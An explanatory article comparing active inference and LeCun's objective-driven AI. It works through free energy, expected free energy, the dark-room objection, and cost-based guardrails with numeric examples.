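# Active inference and objective-driven world models as rival routes to controllable general AI

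## Prediction, surprise and free energy

Active inference and objective-driven AI are two designs for artificial agents that plan with an internal model of their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed active inference from a theory of the brain. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed objective-driven AI in 2022, while also working at Meta. An active inference agent predicts its observations and acts to bring about the ones it prefers, so its goal is an expectation within the model. In LeCun's design, the model only predicts, and separate cost functions specify the goal and the safety limits. Supporters present both as routes to general AI, meaning a system that could learn nearly any task a person can, and they expect people to be able to control it.

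### Planning with a world model

Both designs depend on a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A chess program gets its world model from the rules of the game, but a household robot has to learn what happens when its gripper closes on an egg.

With such a model, an agent can simulate actions before performing them. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the cycle. One module estimates the current state of the world and another proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, a cost function scores them, and the agent adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is low. Control engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control. LeCun's main change is that the agent learns the model, mostly by predicting missing parts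 of its data.

The case for treating this as a separate route to general AI starts from the number of trials reinforcement learning needs. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned them. LeCun (2024) told a Harvard audience that this takes "insane amounts of trials". A program can play a board game millions of times in parallel, but a car can't crash that often, and people learn to drive in about twenty hours. An agent with a world model and a known cost function can calculate how bad an action would be without carrying it out. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because some reinforcement learning agents also learn world models.

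Dawid and LeCun objected to scaling language models, arguing that text omits most of what animals and children learn by handling things and that the models of 2023 could not reason or plan. The second objection is weaker now. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) argues for active inference but grants that systems built on language models rival or exceed human experts in programming and document work. De Vries sees the remaining gap in robotics, where a team of toddlers would probably beat the humanoid robots that won the 2025 RoboCup football final. The argument for world models is now strongest in physical action and in learning from few attempts.

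Friston and LeCun disagree about how a world model should express uncertainty. A language model can give a probability to every word in its dictionary, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore gives up probabilities for such data and has the model predict abstract representations instead, in an architecture called JEPA. Friston keeps the probabilities and formulates active inference in terms of them.

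### Surprise and its upper bound

A generative model is a world model written as probabilities of hidden states and of the observations they produce. A hidden state, s, is a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as whether a door down the corridor is open. An observation, o, is what the agent's sensors receive. The model has a prior p(s), the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation given each state. Their product is the joint probability p(o,s). Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, add probabilities for how states change under each action. They also distinguish the agent's generative model, which can be wrong, from the "generative process", the environment that actually produces the observations.

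The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise in this sense is a mathematical quantity, not a feeling. It depends on the model, so being out of water is surprising for a fish but not for a cat.

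Entropy is average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.06, because tails is very surprising but rarely happens.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution, q, differs from another, p. It is the average of ln(q/p), weighted by q. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

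Surprise is often impossible to compute because an agent must find p(o) by adding up p(o,s) over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. The sum has 10^80 terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe.

Variational free energy, F, avoids the sum. The agent holds a belief q(s), which here means only an adjustable probability distribution over hidden states, and calculates

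F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q stands for the average weighted by q. The agent has both ingredients: q is its own belief, and the generative model supplies p(o,s). The reason F is useful appears when one rewrites p(o,s) as p(s|o) times p(o), where p(s|o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes after the observation:

F = D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The first term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it cannot be negative. The last term is the surprise, which does not depend on the agent's belief q. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two are equal when q is the exact posterior. The agent can move q towards the posterior by adjusting it until F stops falling, without calculating p(o).

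A small example illustrates the bound. A robot's model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a door being open and 0.8 to it being closed. Its sensor detects light through the doorway with probability 0.8 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is closed. When the sensor detects light, the joint probabilities are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "open and light" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "closed and light". They add up to 0.24, so the surprise is −ln 0.24 ≈ 1.427. The exact posterior is 0.16/0.24 = 2/3 for open and 1/3 for closed.

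Suppose the robot ignores the light and keeps its old belief of 0.2 and 0.8. Then

F = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.16) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.08) = 0.045 + 1.842 = 1.887

which is 0.460 above the surprise. With the exact posterior, both fractions inside the logarithms come to 1/0.24, so

F = ⅔ × ln(1/0.24) + ⅓ × ln(1/0.24) = 1.427

and the gap has closed. Overshooting costs something too, as a belief of 0.95 shows:

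| Belief that the door is open | F | Gap above the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the old belief) | 1.887 | 0.460 |
| 0.50 | 1.486 | 0.059 |
| 0.667 (exact posterior) | 1.427 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.669 | 0.242 |

F also equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior and accuracy is the average log-likelihood of the observation under the new belief. The robot that kept its old belief had zero complexity, so its F of 1.887 came entirely from poor accuracy. The exact posterior adds 0.511 in complexity but reduces the contribution from poor accuracy to 0.916. Minimising F therefore favours the smallest change in belief that explains the data reasonably well.

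In larger problems engineers restrict q to a convenient family, such as bell curves, and some gap between F and surprise usually remains. De Vries treats that gap as the amount inference adds to F, and points out that a model with higher surprise can still reach a lower F if its inference is accurate enough to keep the gap small.

No belief can bring F below 1.427 while the sensor reports light, so F can fall further only if the observation changes. The model assigns darkness a probability of 0.76, so its surprise is only 0.274. If the robot can push the door shut, the light will probably vanish and F can fall a long way. Active inference bases goal-directed action on this possibility of making the world fit the robot's prior.

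### From Helmholtz to Friston

Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, had the underlying idea in the 1860s. He reasoned that signals from the retina could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see depth and perceive objects as keeping the same size and colour. According to *Predictions not commands*, a paper on the motor system, he concluded that the brain must work out the causes of its sensations by "unconscious inference". He also defined thermodynamic free energy, the most work a system can do at constant temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun (2020) note in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* that he never connected the two ideas.

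Machine-learning researchers made the connection in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced the variational method, which approximates the posterior with an adjustable distribution instead of computing it directly. Peter Dayan, Hinton and two colleagues then designed the "Helmholtz machine", a neural network with one pathway that infers hidden causes from inputs and another that generates simulated inputs from hidden causes. They could describe its learning as minimising variational free energy. This quantity is called free energy because, like free energy in physics, it combines an energy term with an entropy term. It measures beliefs against a model and does not involve heat or work.

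Friston carried the method into neuroscience. As Bogacz (2017) explains in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Friston's framework extends predictive coding, a model of the visual system by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard. In Friston's version, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, which send back the errors. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) proposed that the brain lowers one quantity, free energy, both when it infers the causes of a sensation and when it adjusts its connections to learn. The theory did not yet explain action.

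Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) added action to the free-energy account in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*. Their agents lowered free energy by changing their beliefs and by acting to change what they sensed. They tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to back away from its goal to gather speed for the climb. Instead of a reward, they gave the agent a probability distribution over the states they wanted it to occupy, and they reported behaviour that matched what conventional methods produce. They presented the work only as a proof of concept on a toy problem. By 2010 Friston was proposing free energy as a common framework for several existing theories of the brain.

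### A principle and an agent design

The free-energy principle is Friston's claim that systems which persist can be described as minimising variational free energy. The 2009 version of the argument begins with living things. An animal has to stay within a limited range of states, or it stops being that kind of animal. Its states must therefore have low entropy, so over time it must avoid surprise. It cannot compute surprise, but it can keep down variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Friston and colleagues report that people who first meet this conclusion tend to object that it means they should sit in a dark room. They answer that this works for a while, as going to bed does, until thirst or low blood sugar puts the body into states that are surprising for that kind of animal.

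Later versions rest on physics. De Vries lists the assumptions:

- The system and its surroundings change under a mixture of regular forces and random noise.
- Over the long run they settle into a stable pattern of more and less probable states.
- A boundary of sensory and active states, called a Markov blanket, separates the inside of the system from the outside.

Given these, the internal and active states tend to drift towards more probable, or less surprising, configurations. Treating the internal states as beliefs about the outside is a further step, which de Vries says the dynamics do not require. Critics dispute how much the derivation explains.

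To build an active inference agent, an engineer has to write or train a generative model, put the preferred outcomes into it, choose a family of beliefs and pick an algorithm that treats perception, learning and action as inference. Plans need a separate score, expected free energy, because an observation that has not happened yet has no surprise to bound. Researchers use the same construction to model animals and people. Gottwald and Braun distinguish two readings of any such model: the agent either carries out the computation or merely behaves as if it did. The free-energy principle needs only the second, weaker reading, but a robot's software has to run the computation.

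Evidence for the principle is therefore not evidence that the design works well. An active inference robot can fail without refuting the principle, and even if the principle is true, engineers cannot use it alone to decide which robot to build. De Vries aims to persuade engineers but offers no benchmark comparisons with other methods. Engineers can also adopt the design without relying on the physics. De Vries does this himself, starting from the rules of probability, and calls it the "low road", after Parr and colleagues.

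### "Free energy" in LeCun's models

LeCun's work contains a free energy too, and the shared name invites confusion. An energy-based model gives a number, the energy, to each combination of variables. Compatible combinations, such as snow and slow driving, get low energies, and incompatible ones get high energies. If the energy E also depends on a hidden variable z, Dawid and LeCun can merge all the values of z into one score:

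F(x,y) = −(1/β) ln ∫ exp(−βE(x,y,z)) dz

Here x is what the model already has, y is a candidate answer, and β sets how strongly the lowest energies dominate. The formula has no belief q, so there is nothing for an agent to adjust, but it is closely related to Friston's variational free energy. Gottwald and Braun show that the minimum of variational free energy is the negative logarithm of the summed joint probabilities. Setting each energy to −ln p(o,s) and β to 1 makes LeCun's formula equal to this minimum, which is the surprise. The robot's two energies would be 1.833 for an open door and 2.526 for a closed one, and the formula combines them into 1.427.

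LeCun's energies usually have no such meaning. They come in arbitrary units, and nothing makes the corresponding probabilities add up to one, so the merged score does not generally equal surprise. Dawid and LeCun also use the energy only to find answers, and they train the model with a separate loss function, whereas Friston's agents lower the same F when they infer and when they learn. Because merging takes a lot of computation, Dawid and LeCun often take the single lowest energy instead, which for the robot would be 1.833. With this approach, the model does not have to calculate a probability for every possible video frame. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that it also makes uncertainty harder to interpret and that engineers cannot simply combine two separately trained models, because their energies are on different scales.

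## Active inference: goals written as expected observations

The robot in the doorway could lower its free energy by shutting the door. Friston and his collaborators use this mechanism to give an agent goals, by writing the outcomes they want into its model as expected outcomes.

### Wanting as expecting

In statistics, the evidence for a model is p(o), the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. An agent that keeps its surprise low therefore keeps the evidence for its own model high. Supporters of active inference call this self-evidencing, a term from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) is a white paper for VERSES, a company that set out to build AI on active inference. It treats model evidence as the only thing an agent needs to optimise. In this account, the agent perceives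 by fitting its beliefs to the data, learns by fitting the model's parameters, and acts by choosing whatever it expects to yield the most evidence.

The white paper attaches a condition to the last of these: the model must encode preferences as prior beliefs. Otherwise, an agent gathering evidence for its model would have no reason to eat or finish a job. When preferences are encoded this way, a model of a healthy animal assigns a high probability to being fed, so hunger counts as evidence against the model, and the animal can remove that evidence by eating.

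Friston distinguishes this from reward-seeking. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective as maximising the evidence for a model of rewarded behaviour, within limits set by costs. It also treats reward and punishment as different in kind. A reward marks states that the agent is likely to revisit, while a punishment marks states that it would never occupy. In the paper's method, the agent first rules out moves into punished states, then looks for the shortest path to a rewarded one.

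An active inference agent plans by supposing that it has achieved its goals and asking which actions would most probably have led there, according to a summary quoted in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024).

Engineers give an active inference agent two probability distributions over future observations. One is a forecast, q(o|π), of what the agent will observe if it follows policy π, a candidate sequence of actions. The other is the goal prior, P*(o), which encodes what the agent prefers to observe. The two are separate because an agent that literally expected to get what it wanted would have no reason to act. A robot that was sure of being fed whatever it did, for example, would have no reason to look for food. De Vries makes the separation explicit by multiplying a predictive model by a preference prior. An agent can then forecast that it will probably go hungry even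 though P* assigns a high probability to finding food, and it acts to bring the forecast closer to P*.

### From observation to action

Torresan and colleagues describe a typical agent of this kind, with a finite list of states, observations and actions. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It infers the current state. After each observation it adjusts its belief q(s) to lower variational free energy, as the robot did when it saw light through the door.
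2. It predicts the results of each policy. The model's transition probabilities carry the belief forward to future states, q(s|π), and the likelihood turns those states into a forecast of observations, q(o|π).
3. It gives each policy a score, the expected free energy G(π), adding up the scores of the future steps as far ahead as the agent plans.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The agent computes exp(−γG) for every policy and divides each result by their total, so that a lower G means a higher probability. The number γ is a precision: the larger it is, the more strongly the agent favours the best score.
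5. It acts. It can take the first action of the most probable policy, draw a policy at random according to the probabilities, or add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action.
6. It learns, by counting how often states, actions and observations occurred together and updating the model's probabilities from the counts.

The choice of rule in the fifth step can change what the agent does. Suppose one policy begins with a left turn and has a probability of 0.4, while two others begin with a right turn and have 0.3 each. An agent that follows the most probable policy turns left. Under the rule Torresan and colleagues use, the agent adds up the probabilities for each first turn and goes right, by 0.6 to 0.4.

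Some versions add terms to the fourth step. Torresan and colleagues give extra weight to policies that fit the observations so far. De Vries includes a prior for habits and, to discourage speculative plans, a penalty on plans whose predicted future departs from what the learned model predicts. In all these versions the goal enters through G.

### Two ways to write expected free energy

Since a plan's observations haven't happened yet, G averages over the ones that the agent forecasts. (Whether G really follows from variational free energy, or is a separate assumption, is a matter of dispute.) The first of its two common forms is

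G(π) = D_KL(q(o|π) ‖ P*(o)) + E_q(s|π)[H(p(o|s))]

where H stands for entropy. The first term is risk, the divergence of the forecast from the goal prior. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. A dark kitchen has high ambiguity, because the camera returns much the same noise whether or not there is an egg on the table. Switching on the light lowers it.

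Risk measures the mismatch between the distribution of a policy's outcomes and P*, so minimizing risk is not quite the same as getting as much food as possible. If P* assigns 0.8 to food, a policy that delivers food every time has a risk of −ln 0.8, or 0.223. A policy whose outcomes matched P* exactly, failing to deliver food 20% of the time, would have a risk of zero.

The second form is

G(π) = −E_q(o|π)[ln P*(o)] − E_q(o|π)[D_KL(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))]

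Pragmatic value is the average of ln P*(o), which is higher when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. Epistemic value is the average divergence between the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation and its belief before, which is large when the agent expects to learn a lot. Both terms have minus signs in G, so an agent that minimises G seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

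The two forms are equal because risk is the negative pragmatic value minus the entropy of the forecast observations. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain if the agent knew the state. Subtracting ambiguity from the entropy of the forecast observations gives the information that the observation carries about the state, so risk plus ambiguity equals the negative pragmatic value minus that information. Engineers can also define P* over hidden states. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) shows that risk plus ambiguity is then at least as high as the score from the second form, and usually higher.

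Epistemic value can come from learning about the present state, such as which room holds the egg, or about the model's parameters, such as how often the gripper slips. The formula above covers only the first kind. For an agent that is still learning its model, the formula has a further term for the second.

Supporters value this formula because it puts goals and information on one scale, so nobody has to set a separate bonus for exploration. If P* assigns 0.8 to food and 0.05 to nothing, finding food instead of nothing is worth ln 16, or 2.77. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or 0.693, so the food is worth as much as four coin tosses. The trade-off between goals and information still depends on how sharply P* distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and whoever writes P* decides that.

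The sharpness of P* is a case of precision, the confidence that sets the weight of a prediction or preference. A precise P* makes the agent give up information to reach its goal, while a vague one leaves it freer to explore. Sensors have precision too, and an agent that assigns high precision to a sensor changes its belief more when the reading is unexpected.

### Guessing or reading the sign

As a small example of how these terms fit together, suppose a robot is in a maze where food is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm. The robot has two steps and must stay in the first arm it enters, so after a wrong guess it spends the second step looking at an empty arm. It can instead use the first step to read a sign that always points to the food. P* assigns 0.8 to food, 0.05 to nothing and 0.075 to each of the two possible sign readings, so reading the sign has a lower pragmatic value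 than the average result of a guess.

If the robot guesses, it is equally likely to find food or nothing. The negative pragmatic value of the first step is the average of 0.223 and 2.996, which is 1.609. The robot learns where the food is from either result, so the epistemic value is ln 2, or 0.693. On the second step, it sees the same thing and learns nothing new. If the robot reads the sign first instead, the negative pragmatic value of that step is −ln 0.075, or 2.590, and the epistemic value is also 0.693. It then walks to the food.

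| Plan | Step | Negative pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| Guess | 2 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Guess | Total | 3.219 | 0.693 | 2.526 |
| Read the sign, then follow it | 1 | 2.590 | 0.693 | 1.897 |
| Read the sign, then follow it | 2 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Read the sign, then follow it | Total | 2.813 | 0.693 | 2.120 |

Reading the sign has a lower G than guessing, 2.12 against 2.53. Writing G as risk plus ambiguity gives the same values. The hidden state and the robot's position fully determine each observation here, so ambiguity is zero. The risk of the first step is 0.916 for guessing and 1.897 for reading the sign.

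The robot reads the sign because that plan provides the information before the irreversible choice. Both plans yield exactly the same amount of information, so curiosity doesn't explain the choice. A robot that ignored epistemic value but looked ahead in the same way would also read the sign, since 2.813 is less than 3.219.

If the sign were right only 95% of the time, reading it would have an ambiguity of 0.199 and the plan would score 2.26. Below about 85%, guessing would be the better plan.

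Precision determines how consistently the robot acts on the difference. With γ at 1, the softmax assigns a probability of 0.43 to reading the sign and 0.29 to each arm, so a robot that sampled its action from these probabilities would guess an arm more than half the time. With γ at 10, the probability of reading the sign rises to 0.97.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

The score of 2.12 assumes that the robot will go left if the sign points left and right if it points right. The original planning scheme in active inference couldn't represent such a plan because its policies were fixed sequences of actions, such as "read the sign, then go left". The sign would point right half the time, so the scheme scores the second step as a blind guess. This adds 0.916 to the first step's 1.897, for a total of 2.81.

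Guessing gets a score of 1.83, which is too favorable. The usual method scores each step from what the robot knows now, so it counts the discovery of the food's location twice, once on each step. The robot would therefore guess. It would still guess without the double counting, because both scores rise, to 3.51 for the sign and 2.53 for guessing. The robot fails because it doesn't anticipate that it will know more later, though if it happened to read the sign it would still use it well, since it replans after each observation.

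*Sophisticated Inference* sets out the remedy. The term "sophisticated" comes from economics, where it describes people who have beliefs about beliefs, including their own. A sophisticated agent asks what it would believe after each possible result of an action and what it would then do. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) gives the rule in a form that suits the sign example:

G(action) = negative pragmatic value of the next observation − its epistemic value + average G of the actions that would follow

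The last term makes the rule recursive, because the agent calculates each later G in the same way. The agent therefore searches a tree that branches at every action and every possible observation, updating its beliefs at each branch. Five possible actions over four steps already make 625 action sequences, before counting observations. Friston and colleagues keep the tree manageable by dropping branches whose probability falls below 1 in 16. They also average over later actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities, instead of assuming that the agent will always take the best one. With the two arms as the options and γ at 1, this averaging raises the score for reading the sign from 2.12 to 2.28, which still beats guessing.

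The recursion resembles Richard Bellman's principle in control theory that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from wherever its first steps lead. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) reports a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues about this connection. As preferences become extremely sharp, fixed action sequences chosen by expected free energy are optimal in Bellman's sense one step ahead but not in general beyond that, while the recursive scheme is optimal over any finite number of steps. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) accordingly describes the standard scheme as myopic. The proof concerns the limit in which the goal outweighs curiosity, so it shows that sophisticated agents can match optimal reward-seekers, not that they do better.

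Friston and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One upper arm held a reward and the other a shock, while the lower arm held a cue that was right 95% of the time. Each of the 32 trials allowed two moves, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. A sophisticated rat that planned two moves ahead read the cue confidently until trial 16, then went straight for the reward. A rat that planned one move ahead read the cue less confidently but stopped at trial 10, so it did slightly better. A third rat, which gave no weight to epistemic value, was indifferent between reading the cue and staying where it was.

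The difference between the rats became clear when the cue was made mildly unpleasant. The sophisticated rat put up with it and switched to the reward at trial 12, while the one-move rat stayed at the starting point for the whole experiment. This is good evidence that looking further ahead helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the recursion, because the one-move rat also had a shorter horizon. A rat that compared fixed sequences of two moves would have been a fairer test.

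In a larger maze, an 8 × 8 grid with unpleasant squares between the rat and its target, success depended on how far ahead the rat planned. Rats that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near the target, because every route onward first led somewhere worse. A rat that planned four moves ahead took the shortest path, which was eight moves long. When Friston and colleagues removed the target and the rat's knowledge of the maze, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Without epistemic value, it returned to its starting square and stayed there. These worlds are tiny, and the researchers wrote the structure of the rat's model by hand.

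### The dark room

The motionless rat brings to mind the dark room objection, the best-known objection to Friston's theory. It holds that an agent that avoids surprise should settle where nothing unexpected happens, yet animals don't. A review of Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston's textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the objection in a recent book.

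Friston's early answer was that thirst or low blood sugar would drive an animal out of a dark room. The philosopher Colin Klein saw a gap in this answer. The animal's hunger would worsen in a perfectly predictable way until it died, so if prediction is all that matters, it has no reason to leave.

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gave a fuller answer in a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how varied the raw sensations are, agents should shut themselves in the dark. If it depends on a model, and the model can be anything, then the claim that agents reduce surprise is true by definition.

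Friston accepts that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, but the relevant quantity is H(s|m), their average surprise under the agent's model m. Darkness is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves, while a creature whose model predicts a varied world finds the dark room surprising and leaves. Friston concedes that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

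Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise. A blob of pink pixels appears in the image. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and the second does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. They behave differently because they assign different probabilities, and the rule to minimise surprise doesn't determine which probabilities they should assign. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, will select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that somebody first has to specify the robot's job and the period over which to average.

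This exchange matters more for robots than for animals, because a person chooses what a robot is for, whereas evolution may have supplied an animal's model. In the sign example, suppose the robot can also sit in a dark corner for both steps. If P* gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and scales down the rest to make room, sitting there scores 9.21 and reading the sign scores 2.14, so the robot reads the sign (lower is better). If P* gives darkness 0.5 and halves everything else, sitting in the dark scores 1.39 and reading the sign scores 3.51, so the robot stays in the corner. Friston is right that the dark room attracts only agents whose priors favour it, but his answer leaves the robot's designer to choose those priors.

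Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that explaining behaviour by people's predictions about themselves risks being empty. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Either people don't really have these predictions, in which case the account is false, or the account can fit any behaviour, in which case it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky objected that calling the behaviour "rewarding" added nothing to the observation that people do it.

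Critics also ask why a thirsty agent should act. If the agent predicts that it is drinking water when it isn't, it can remove the mismatch by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. Treating the prediction as fixed doesn't help much, since people do revise it when they fast or go on hunger strike.

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), one of two replies, argues that agents hold optimistic predictions about themselves and that a prediction's precision determines whether it acts as a goal or as a belief. A precise prediction of drinking resists contrary evidence and drives action. In a hunger striker, a political conviction temporarily has more precision than the signals from the stomach. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths but keeps failing tests eventually lowers her expectations, so her prediction changes from something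 like a goal to something like a belief.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on expected free energy instead. An agent that minimises expected free energy benefits from gaining information, so it leaves the dark room to explore, even if exploring brings more surprise in the short run. This addresses why agents look for anything new. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates that question from why agents avoid dark rooms, which Friston's point about models addresses.

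Simulations only partly support the reply that curiosity makes an agent explore. Epistemic value led Friston's rat to explore the unfamiliar grid. But in the T-maze with the unpleasant cue, the rat that planned only one move ahead never left its starting point, even though it also had epistemic value. Curiosity got a rat to leave only if the value of the information outweighed the drawbacks of getting it within the rat's planning horizon. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a case even closer to the objection. With a P* that favours transitions the world model is already sure of, the usual rule would make the agent choose the actions from which it expected to learn least. Changing a scaling parameter avoided the problem.

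In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer both groups. They imagine that the dark room has an intravenous drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance, and point out that people would still want to leave. Optimism could explain this only if people predicted the things they want, such as hikes and friends. But calling those predictions optimistic presupposes the desires that prediction was supposed to replace. Seth and colleagues also had not specified how far ahead agents minimise expected free energy, such as over a day or a lifetime.

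Sun and Firestone's best example is a pessimistic prediction. Someone going out expects to drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfilled themselves, her expectation would make her drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues could reply that this prediction lacks the precision to drive action, but she may be quite certain of it and still try to prevent it. Klein agreed with Sun and Firestone, arguing that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

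The rejoinder is a strong criticism of active inference as a complete theory of the mind, but a weaker one of active inference as a way of building agents. An engineer who writes P* is openly specifying desires, and the planning horizon that Seth and colleagues left vague is a number in the program. The drinker's case is also no problem for an agent that keeps its forecast separate from its goal prior. The forecast q(o|π) for the policy of taking plenty of cash includes the likely hangover, but P* gives a clear head higher probability, so leaving the cash at home scores better. However, this solution gives up the claim that a single kind of state, prediction, can replace both belief and desire, because the forecast serves as the belief and P* as the desire.

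## Objective-driven AI: goals written as costs

An objective-driven agent keeps its forecasts in a world model and its goals in a separate cost module. LeCun (2022) set out the whole design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he called a position paper. He wrote that others had already proposed almost all of its ideas and that he was suggesting a way to fit them together.

### The modules

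The agent has these parts:

- Perception turns sensor readings, x, into a representation of the current state, s, which is a list of numbers.
- The world model predicts future states and also fills in facts about the present that the sensors miss.
- The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that scores how bad a state is. LeCun compares it to pain and hunger.
- The critic is a trained function that estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later.
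- The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them.
- The short-term memory stores past and predicted states together with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals.

All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. The cost of a state is

C(s) = Σ_i u_i IC_i(s) + Σ_j v_j TC_j(s)

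where each IC is one intrinsic cost and each TC is one part of the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for overheating and a low battery, as well as drives such as curiosity and an aversion to human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", which LeCun usually calls guardrails. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

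The critic learns from states stored in memory and the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time after each one. It adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its estimate. After a few trips that ended with a flat battery, the critic would assign a high cost to setting out with the battery at 10%. The agent can then account for consequences beyond the last step it simulates.

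### Planning as model predictive control

The planning procedure is that of model predictive control, as LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, acknowledges. The agent repeats this cycle:

1. It encodes the present, s_0 = Enc(x).
2. It imagines a sequence of actions, a_0, a_1 and so on, up to a horizon of T steps.
3. It applies the world model once per step, s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t), to get a predicted path of states.
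4. It adds up the costs along the path.
5. It changes the actions to lower the total and returns to the third step, until it finds nothing better.
6. It carries out the first action, observes the result and starts again.

For the fifth step, the agent can follow the slope of the cost if the cost changes smoothly with the actions. If the choices are distinct, such as left or right at a fork, it needs another method, such as tree search. In LeCun's lectures the total combines a task cost for the final state with guardrail costs for every state on the way:

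J = C_task(s_T) + Σ_t Σ_k w_k G_k(s_t)

Each G_k is a guardrail and w_k is its weight.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists LeCun's examples of guardrails, including one against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot has to take a knife to a counter four metres away, and a person is standing on the direct route. The task cost is the distance left to the counter, in metres, at the end of the plan. The guardrail adds 10 for each predicted state in which the knife is within a metre of someone, and the direct route has one such state.

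| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go around the table | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot goes around the table. If the guardrail added only 0.5, the robot would go straight past the person, because 0.5 is less than 1. A valuable enough task can therefore outweigh a guardrail written as an added cost. An absolute constraint would exclude the direct route whatever the task was worth, but the designer would then have to decide what the robot should do when every plan breaks a rule. LeCun's diagrams show costs that the agent adds up, while his descriptions often have the agent acting "subject to" guardrails, so he leaves both versions open.

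The person may also move. LeCun uses a latent variable, z, to represent what the agent cannot know, and the agent runs its predictions for several values of z. If there is a 10% chance that the person will step into the robot's way behind the table, going around has an average cost of 2, which is still the lowest total. Its worst-case cost is 11, so a robot that plans for the worst case stays put. LeCun mentions planning for the average and for the worst case but does not choose between them.

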